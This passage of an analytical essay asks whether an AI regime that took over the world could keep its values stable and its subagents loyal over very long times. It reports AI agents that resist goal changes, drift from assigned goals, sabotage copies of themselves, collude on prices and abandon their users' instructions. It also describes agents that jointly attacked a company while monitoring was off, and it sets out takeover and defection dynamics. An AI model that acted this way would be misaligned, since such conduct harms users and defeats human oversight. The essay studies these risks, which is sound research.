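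A common-cause failure can defeat all of these schemes. If a manufacturing defect flips the same bit in 11 of 21 copies, the next repair will overwrite the 10 good copies with the wrong value. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys the check bits along with the data. If a power surge turns on every wire in one of von Neumann's bundles, the clean-up circuits will preserve the false signal.

### Machines that build their own replacements

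A regime can copy its data to a new disk when the old one wears out, but a factory has to make the new disk. Over a billion years the factories would wear out too, and machines would have to build their own replacements again and again. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that this process tends to break down. He proposes this to explain why nobody has found alien probes that travel from star to star and build copies of themselves from local materials.

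Kowald compares the probes to living cells. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which contain protein, so a faulty ribosome can help make even faultier ones. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate levels off. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an "error catastrophe". Machines that cut, weld and weigh imprecisely could deteriorate in the same way "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

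In Kowald's illustrative model, each generation of probes works only 95% as well as the one before and takes longer to reproduce. After 45 generations, performance falls below 10% of the original and reproduction stops. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home.

Error correction protects the blueprint, but this helps only if the factory checks its products against the blueprint. Kowald's model leaves out such checks and assumes that losses always accumulate. If each generation instead added new faults that lowered performance by 5 percentage points, but inspection removed half of the faults inherited from the previous generation, performance would settle at 90% of its full level. The measuring instruments could also drift, but a factory could recalibrate them against things that don't wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular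 kind of atom.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoided the catastrophe, but thinks they would have no motive to. Mortal builders want results within their lifetimes, and greater accuracy takes more time and equipment. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI regime that intends to last a billion years. Living cells have also been making ribosomes for more than 3 billion years, which shows that copying can continue for that long. However, natural selection has removed faulty cells throughout that time, whereas a regime would have to rely on inspection.

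A self-sufficient factory needs every process that turns raw ore into finished parts, including awkward ones such as making electrical insulation and packaging for computer chips. Its materials also age. A metallurgist raises these problems as a suspicion in Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), and asks whether anyone has worked out the full chain of processes even for iron parts. The problem is much less serious on Earth, where the world economy already makes all its own parts, but a small backup site might be unable to rebuild that economy by itself.

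### Natural disasters and backup sites

Keeping copies in distant places protects against fires, earthquakes and other local accidents. The calculation that *AGI and Lock-in* refers to puts five protected copies of the petabyte at separate sites. It assumes each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its copy on any given day, and the regime replaces a lost copy within a day. If the losses are independent, there is a 99.96% chance that the five sites will go a billion years without all losing their copies on the same day.

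If a shared fault had even a one in a trillion chance per day of wiping out all five sites, the data's chance of surviving would fall to about 69%. A bad update to the repair software could be such a fault, because every site would probably run the same program. The regime could reduce this risk by using different software at different sites and updating the sites one at a time.

Natural disasters could also strike every site at once. An AI regime would have even odds of lasting a billion years only if its natural risk were about 1,400 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 per century that Ord estimates for humanity.

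A reduction that large is plausible, because the main natural risks to humanity are pandemics, impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and machines would be less vulnerable to all of them. Machines cannot catch biological diseases. Something like a computer virus could evolve among them by accident, but Finnveden and colleagues think a careful institution could make this very improbable. Biological viruses evolve through copying errors, and error correction would remove nearly all such errors when machines copy data.

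Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions can become global disasters because they fill the atmosphere with dust, which blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. A computing site with a nuclear reactor, or with enough stored energy for several years, could keep running in the dark. Only the sites near the impact or eruption would suffer direct damage.

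A much larger object could melt the Earth's surface and destroy every site on the ground, however many there were. But such impacts are much rarer, and an advanced regime could probably detect and deflect the object.

Ord's estimate is about people, though, and machines have weaknesses of their own. A severe solar storm does little direct harm to living things but could knock out power grids over a large part of the world. Backup sites would therefore need their own shielded generators. They would also need separate supplies of spare parts, because losing a chip factory they all depended on could eventually shut them all down.

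Plants, animals and other complex life on Earth will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably engulf the planet in 7 to 8 billion. To last longer, a regime would have to put copies of itself elsewhere in space or find a way to prevent this.

### Preserving what a goal means

Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve values perfectly. It considers this dangerous because error correction would protect a bad regime's goals as well as a good one's. Error correction can preserve a computer's data, including the text of a goal, and ensure that its programs run correctly, but it cannot prevent an AI's values from changing as it learns.

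Some texts have survived for thousands of years, but people still disagree about what they mean. We can still read the Bible, but as *AGI and Lock-in* points out, we can't find out what the people who wrote it would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create. An AI regime could answer such questions better by asking the minds it had saved.

Suppose the founders of a regime told it to preserve democracy, and a million years later most of the population were AI systems that could copy themselves overnight. The founders might not have specified whether every copy should have a vote. The regime could start up a stored judge who had discussed the meaning of democracy with the founders at length, and error correction could ensure that every bit of that judge was unchanged. But the judge's decision might still depend on which facts about the new world the judge heard, and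 in what order.

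## Would its values drift as it learns and builds successors?

An AI regime could hardly avoid learning, because its agents would have to deal with new inventions, places and threats. It would probably also want to replace those agents periodically with more capable systems. Either process could cause its values to drift, even if every computer worked perfectly.

### Goals mixed up with skills

Designers might be able to store an AI's goal in a separate file, for example as a utility function, which is a formula that scores every possible outcome. The goal would then stay the same however much the AI learned, unless somebody edited the file. To preserve the goal, the regime would only have to keep enough copies of the file.

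Human minds don't seem to keep goals separate from knowledge. *AGI and Lock-in* describes human values as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so learning something new can also change what a person cares about. Similarly, training a present-day language model adjusts billions of numbers at once, and engineers can't point to a separate set that holds the model's goals.

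Suppose a regime's police AI has the goal of keeping citizens safe and learns that watching them closely usually works. If training rewards this habit for long enough, the AI may keep watching people even when it no longer makes them safer. Researchers call it "intrinsification" when an AI comes to pursue as an end something it once pursued only as a means. No malfunction is involved, since every update made the AI better at its job at the time.

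Hanson doubts that an AI's goals would stay separate from what it learns, and points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that individual people change their values during their lives.

But people may be a poor guide to designed minds. Finnveden and colleagues list the usual causes of change in human values as ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and physical conditions such as hunger. Evolution probably made us susceptible to at least some of these. Humans follow rough goals that used to lead to many descendants, rather than consciously aiming to have as many as possible, and the most useful rough goals at 15 are not the most useful at 50. A designed mind would not need to get hungry, age or respond to social pressure. If developers could make an AI aim directly at the goal they were training it for, training would be unlikely to favour a change of goal.

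This is a good answer for hunger, ageing and social pressure, but an AI would still have to take in new information. It also assumes that developers understand how training shapes an AI's goals, and at present they don't. Hanson's doubts fit the AI systems that exist today. Finnveden and colleagues describe what people could build with enough time and effort, which is enough to support their claim that stability is feasible. But a singleton that arose in the near future might start out with minds much like today's.

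### When concepts change their meaning

Learning could still disrupt a goal stored in its own file, because the goal would refer to concepts that the AI might later revise. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gave this problem its name. An "ontology" is an agent's picture of what the world contains. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal defined in terms of the old one may no longer make sense.

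In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Its utility function assigns 1 to the last of four places and 0 to the others, and has no entry for a fifth.

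De Blanc's solution is to search for the best translation between the two pictures. A good translation lets the agent predict the effects of its steps about equally well in either picture, and matches places that look the same. A program searched from ten random starting points, and the table shows the best result, rounded. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

| Place in the new picture | Matching place in the old picture | Score if the goal was the right-hand end | Score if the goal was the second place from the left |
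|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives well, and the agent still walks to the right-hand end. With the other goal, it would now get half the maximum score for standing in the middle of the corridor. Nobody gave it that preference, which came from the method of translation, and a different method might have produced a different one. Even the same program produced several different translations, depending on where it started.

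Real concepts are much harder to translate than places in a corridor. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model of the world might not mention them. An AI regime could have the same problem with a rule such as "keep every citizen alive". If it became possible to pause a citizen's mind for a thousand years and then restart it, the founders' idea of being alive might not settle whether doing so broke the rule.

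De Blanc calls the translation method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid having to translate its goal if the goal were defined by what its sensors report, since the sensors can stay the same when its model of the world changes. But the agent might then tamper with its sensors. For example, a regime whose goal was to see zero crimes on a dashboard could achieve it by disabling the display.

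Some changes of this kind are sensible responses to new facts. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests ways to tell these from drift. One sign of drift is that a less-informed version of the AI, after hearing a fair summary of what the newer version wants, is sure that the newer version has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken. Another is that the AI's verdict depends on the order in which it hears the arguments. But the original AI may have no view about paused minds. The regime would then have to invent an answer, and different parts of it might invent different ones.

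### Would an AI protect its own goals?

Drift would be less of a danger if the AI worked to prevent it. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value playing checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

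An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this "goal-content integrity". The reasoning applies to a very wide range of goals, but only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. A sensible agent will still change its plans when it learns something new. Bostrom thinks software agents may have even more reason to preserve their goals than to preserve themselves, because a program that can copy itself exactly doesn't need any particular copy to last.

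Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- It wants others to trust it, so it adopts a goal of keeping its promises and lets them check that it has done so.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Part of its utility function is expensive to store and will probably never make a difference, so it deletes that part.

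A singleton would have few powerful outsiders to reassure or please, unless it met aliens. It would also be unlikely to sell or surrender its goals, because a regime that rules the world is neither very poor nor defeated. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

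The other exceptions could still apply. Founders who hoped their regime would become wiser might give it a goal of improving its own values. Deleting goals to save space could also be harmful, because a regime that had gone 100 million years without meeting aliens might delete its instructions for dealing with them.

Even if an AI has a motive to keep its goals, as the argument claims, it might lack the ability. The argument also assumes that the AI has definite goals. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. People sometimes even choose to change their values. For example, someone who doesn't care much about children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

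Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions. That would give them definite goals to protect, but the clarifying could go wrong. An AI whose values were a tangle of habits would have to decide which habits were real goals and how much of one goal to give up for another. Two copies that learned different things before deciding might reach different answers, and each would have a reason to defend its own answer.

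An AI also can't resist a change that it doesn't notice. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift in today's AI agents is hard to catch because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. If every version of an AI checked only that the next version was close to itself, many small changes could add up to a version that the first would have resisted. A regime could reduce this danger by comparing each version with a saved original.

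### The singleton's own alignment problem

An AI that had taken over the world would face its own alignment problem when it wanted to build something more capable than itself. It could copy itself and be certain of the copy's goals. But a more capable successor might need a new design, and the AI would have to understand that design well enough to give the successor the right goals.

Suppose an AI seized power because training had given it goals that its makers never intended. Its own history would show that those training methods were unreliable. If it used the same methods to build a successor, it could lose control of the successor, as humans had lost control of it. It might not even be able to write down the goals it wanted to pass on.

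An AI singleton would have some advantages over today's AI companies in aligning its successors. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution needs to solve only a relatively simple version of the alignment problem. It could use roughly human-level AI, accept values that were merely similar enough, and use very slow and expensive methods, since it would have no competitors. Finnveden and colleagues have human founders in mind, but most of these points also apply to an AI that rules alone, which could, for example, study a successor for ten thousand years before giving it any power.

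The singleton could also decide not to build a successor. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it. An AI that had just taken power might not have this choice, because it might need better systems quickly to stay in control.

The danger from successors depends on the number of redesigns, and only indirectly on time. If each redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a disloyal successor, a regime has about a 90% chance of avoiding one over 100 redesigns, a 37% chance over 1,000, and almost no chance over 10,000. A regime that stopped redesigning its agents at technological maturity might therefore face most of this risk in its first few centuries.

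### Could an AI prove that its successor is safe?

A very cautious AI might refuse to build any successor it could not prove safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013 and called them "tiling agents", because an agent that approves a successor like itself creates a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor. They found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it difficult for an agent to approve such a successor.

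*Working through a small tiling result* explains the difficulty with a toy example. A program called X decides whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. Its designer wants X and all later programs in the chain to accept the chocolate. A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. The obvious design is for X to accept a successor only if X can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the successor is good.

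X should surely be willing to accept an exact copy of itself, but it can't:

1. X always accepts the chocolate, so X is good if every successor it accepts is good.
2. X accepts every program that it can prove to be good. To prove that X is good, it would therefore have to prove that every *provably* good program really *is* good.
3. According to Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", they also prove the statement itself.
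4. Now consider a program Z that always refuses the chocolate. A proof that X is good would have to cover Z as well, and so would include the claim "if Z is provably good, then Z is good". By Löb's theorem, the axioms would then prove that Z is good.
5. But Z refuses the chocolate, so the axioms also prove that Z is not good, and they contradict themselves.

If the axioms are consistent, X can never prove that its own copy is good, so it has to reject the copy even though the copy is safe. X could still accept successors that reasoned from weaker axioms, because a strong set of axioms can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

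*Working through a small tiling result* also gives a repair, which it credits to a suggestion from 13 years earlier. The repair redefines "good" so that a good program accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. To approve its copy, X now has to prove only that every successor it can prove good is provably good, which is trivially true. In effect, X checks that each successor will come with a proof when the time comes, instead of trying to vouch for every future proof in advance.

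The repair is fragile. X would still reject a successor that looked for a proof that a proof exists, though that seems equally reasonable. Also, the chain actually keeps accepting the chocolate only if the axioms never prove anything false, which X has to assume without proof.

Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid the obstacle altogether. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013 but did not show that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. They sketch basic results showing such approval for agents that maximize expected utility and follow versions of "updateless decision theory", which roughly means choosing the policy that looked best before any evidence came in.

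*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes one of these results, a theorem that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs are coherent and that it already knows every logical consequence of them. No real AI could meet the second condition. The paper tries to replace it with learning, and argues that under certain conditions the agent's average error shrinks towards zero over time.

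A shrinking average error might not be enough for a singleton. If an agent makes a serious mistake at its 10th decision, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on, its average error falls towards zero but the mistakes never stop. One of them could be choosing a disloyal successor.

Research has since moved closer to present-day AI. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on these questions, describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification, and frames the broader problem as when one intelligence can trust another. Demski now models human scientific progress and AI progress as two imperfect reasoners and asks when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. A singleton would have to ask the same question about its successor.

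Löb's theorem rules out one simple route to certainty that a singleton's values will not drift, but it does not show that they would drift. A regime could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty. No program can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program, but a regime could reject any design it could not judge. The definition of "good" is probably a bigger problem, because staying faithful to a constitution is much harder to define exactly than a simple act like accepting some chocolate.

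### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in AI agents that run on language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but never told it directly to change. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal fell below its level in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

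All four models drifted. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger instruction, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

A harder test checked for early signs of intrinsification. The agent had to pursue profit first as a means to cutting emissions later, and then notice when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, some of which had a profit-seeking phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

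Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

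Newer models do better at the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several of them a similar fund to manage and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, and gave them its whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognize the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and in the longest version of the goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did.

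In this small-scale version of succession, a more capable system took over and often treated its predecessor's mistakes as a guide to what it should do. The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, almost all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this task may have been easier because it mostly involved sorting a queue.

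In another test, researchers changed an agent's instructions halfway through, telling it to cut emissions instead of making profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. This sort of inertia might help protect a regime against tampering, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

AI agents can fail suddenly on longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work over long periods, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the agent's memory filling up. They were failures of competence rather than changes of goal, but they suggest that an agent may collapse with little warning even after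 a long record of good behaviour.

These experiments show some ways drift can happen and that models can get better at resisting it. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that keeps learning for thousands of years. The models in the investment tests did not update their networks as they worked, and their goals came from written instructions. An AI might more strongly defend goals it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to stop people from changing the models' values, although nobody had told them to.

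The runs are also far too few and too short. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments in 240 runs, we can be 95% confident that it would make one in fewer than about 1.25% of similar runs. If each run stood for an hour of a regime's work, a thousand years would take nearly 9 million runs. For an even chance of completing them all without a failure, the regime would need a failure rate of about 1 in 13 million per run. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take about 38 million runs without a failure. A rich regime could run that many tests in parallel, but each would start afresh, so none could reveal drift that takes more than an hour to build up.

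## Could its own subagents defect?

Even if an AI ruler's goals never drifted, it would still have to act through subagents, meaning copies, components or delegates that make some decisions themselves. If enough of them turned against it, the regime could fall.

### Why a single ruler has to delegate

A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth through optical fibre. A processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in that time. A planet-wide system would be very slow if every subagent waited for instructions from the centre, so subagents have to decide some things for themselves. The centre also can't know everything its subagents know, because checking every decision as thoroughly as the subagent that made it would mean doing all the work again.

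Subagents have information that the centre lacks, and their incentives may differ from its own. Suppose a regime trains one subagent to prevent blackouts and another to cut costs. Only the first subagent monitors the wear on the power lines, and it will get a bigger budget if it exaggerates that wear. The centre then receives distorted reports, as human governments often do, even though neither subagent is trying to overthrow it.

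Designers could build AI officials without personal ambition, but the grid manager would still exaggerate if its training had rewarded it for doing so.

### How identical copies can come into conflict

A ruler might try to avoid these problems by using only exact copies of itself. Suppose an AI, A, whose goal is "I keep running" makes a copy, B, to help it look after a dam. An accident then leaves enough power for only one of them. Their goals are worded identically, but "I" refers to A in A's goal and to B in B's. A goal that refers to its holder is called agent-relative.

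Suppose two copies of the AI could fight over which one keeps running, with a 20% chance that the fight wrecks the power supply and shuts both down. If each is otherwise equally likely to win, each has a 40% chance of surviving. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, so both should prefer it. But once the coin has landed, the loser will certainly shut down if it keeps the agreement, and may survive if it fights. Unless something can force the loser to comply, both copies can foresee that the agreement will fail, so each has a reason to strike first.

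Two copies of an AI have no reason to fight over which of them runs if the only goal they share is that a dam stays standing. The less useful copy can switch itself off. They might still disagree about facts, such as whether opening the floodgates would save the dam, but they could pool their evidence. Designers could accidentally create a conflict by giving each copy the goal "Finish the task I was given." That goal is agent-relative, meaning that what it requires depends on which copy holds it, so copies with different tasks might fight over the same computer.

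An AI that cared only about its own future could try to prevent conflicts between its copies before it made any. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably want B and C to care equally about each other.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms" of emulations, which are software models that reliably reproduce the behaviour of human brains. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

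To staff an army or a police force, a superorganism would start with one saved mind. It would put copies of that mind through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. If they proved loyal, it could run billions more copies from the same saved state. Each would work briefly, then accept deletion before its experiences could change its values, and a fresh copy would take over.

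Shulman offers several reasons why a copy might accept being deleted and replaced by last night's backup. Some people think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so they might see this as no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed the body and built an identical one elsewhere, though Shulman notes that the survey didn't ask about copies that exist side by side. Others might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do, especially if other copies would carry on their projects.

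Its members' willingness to die would also make the group more productive. It could save a worker's mind at its most alert, then run a fresh copy for each hour-long job and delete that copy afterward. It could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best copies. In war, it might even launch a first strike in which it lost 90% of its members, because it could restore them after rebuilding the hardware.

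An AI singleton might prevent defection more easily than a group of emulated humans would, since its designers wouldn't have to give it any wish to avoid deletion. But if training happened to produce such a wish, every short-lived copy would have a motive to defect before it was deleted.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and that keeping values the same may take a lot of resources. In nature and in human organizations, values are more uniform on small scales than on large ones. For example, people in a firm share more values than people in a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also diverge, and finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of work.

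Hanson also thinks that relying on brief copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. Minds that have specialized in different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, not that they would grow to include a whole civilization.

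Much of this reply is about whether superorganisms would outcompete everyone else. A singleton has already won that competition, so it could accept a less inventive workforce if that made it safer. Somebody also has to enforce contracts, and the enforcers could seize power. Shulman's scheme may therefore be most useful for the army, the police and the systems that train new AI, while the rest of the economy runs on trade.

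Hanson's point about local adaptation is harder to answer. If a fresh copy needs an hour's briefing, a regime that replaces its copies every day loses about 4% of their working time. If the job takes a month to learn, daily replacement is impossible. Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot after the copy has learned what it needs. But the snapshot would also preserve any change in values that happened while the copy was learning, so the regime would have to test the snapshot's loyalty again.

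### One defector, many defectors, or all of them

Suppose a regime has 1,000 subagents, each with a 1% chance of defecting in any year. If they defect independently, about 10 will do so in a typical year, and a year with no defectors will be extremely rare. But the chance that 100 or more defect in the same year is less than 1 in 10^60. If 900 loyal subagents can reliably contain 100 rebels, independent defections pose almost no threat to the regime.

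Suppose the subagents are copies of one model, and each year there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers the same flaw in all of them. This common-cause failure is a hundred times less likely in a given year than the defection of any particular subagent, but it still leaves the regime with less than even odds of lasting 7,000 years.

Copying makes a lone defector easier to contain because no copy is indispensable. A ruler may hesitate to dismiss a general whose skills and connections nobody else has, but an AI regime could shut down a suspect copy and start another within minutes. It could also compare the suspect's decisions with those of other copies. But if all the copies share a flaw, none will stand out, and every replacement will have it too.

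A few independent defections could also grow into a joint one if defectors recruited others. If each defector recruited 0.5 others on average, one defection would lead to about two in total. At 0.9, the total would be about ten, and above one, the rebellion could spread through the whole workforce. Copies may be especially vulnerable to this, because an argument that persuades one will probably persuade many others.

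Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit allies, because it is less likely to achieve the goal alone. Groups of rebels may therefore tend to have more ambitious goals than the average agent. Testing agents one at a time could miss this danger. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not.

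Large animals have a similar problem with defectors. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and cancer starts when one cell mutates and multiplies in a way that harms the body. An elephant weighs about 60 times as much as a person and has far more cells that could become cancerous, yet elephants don't get 60 times as much cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. Part of the explanation may be that elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Bodies can also have common-cause failures. People who inherit a faulty version of TP53 have it in every cell, and most of them develop cancer at some point.

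Elephants are encouraging evidence that a huge collection of copies can keep individual defectors under control. But unlike tumour cells, rebel subagents could plan ahead and persuade others to join them, and they might go on to rule in the regime's place, whereas a tumour usually dies with the body it kills. An elephant's defences also only have to work for several decades, and each of its descendants starts again from a single cell. A singleton would have to keep the same collection of subagents under control for a million years without such a restart.

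### How well AI agents work together today

AI agents can already pursue a common goal in very large teams, at least for a short time. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that Anthropic model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. No human directed them, although they began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier version of the proof, and the leader got 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

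The agents did more than three years of work between them, but the project lasted little more than a day, and a million years is about 300 million times as long. The task also gave them little reason to defect. They were all working on the same proof, a program could check every step of it, and another program screened their commands before they ran. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand copies can coordinate, but weak evidence that they would stay loyal if they could gain by defecting.

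Coordination can fail even when no agent has a reason to defect. In Anthropic's earlier project to prove the same theorem, the first attempts broke down because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving them to a platform that showed which pieces still needed proof solved the problem. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, asked two teams of agents to rebuild a database program from its documentation. Both teams used the same models, but the company had to pause the team with the older design before its second hour because it was out of control. The redesigned team passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours. These cases support Hanson's claim that agents can share a goal and still coordinate badly, though they suggest that better organization can help a lot.

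Larger teams can be harder to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game. With older models, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the teams grew. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided this mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

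Another experiment put three copies of the same model on one project for four hours. Each copy was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. This is an example of the two-copy problem, since each copy was trying to finish its own task.

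How these conflicts ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out. More capable models weren't always more restrained, since the Mythos models often locked the other copies out before making peace. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. A singleton might welcome the peace but worry that its subagents had made the deal among themselves.

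Giving subagents separate responsibilities can also cause milder problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or ordering food for a group. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results.

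Subagents may also fail to tell one another what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent held facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A regime could make serious mistakes like this even if every subagent were loyal.

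Copies also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic's researchers had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at once. Gradient Institute, a research organization, lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways teams of AI agents can fail.

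Agents can work together against the interests of the people they serve, too. In Anthropic's simulated market, agents told to maximize their own profits agreed on minimum prices by the third round. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports collusion and conformity that nobody had asked for, and concludes that safeguards on individual agents aren't enough to prevent them.

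The most serious case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on another company. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents joined the group's discussions in roughly five days. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson says there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to stop or report the others.

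OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, so they were a poor test of a well-guarded workforce. The agents that joined had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. But a regime that relied on loyal copies to report disloyal ones would have reason to worry. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they monitor.

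## How could an institution be designed to last despite drift and defection?

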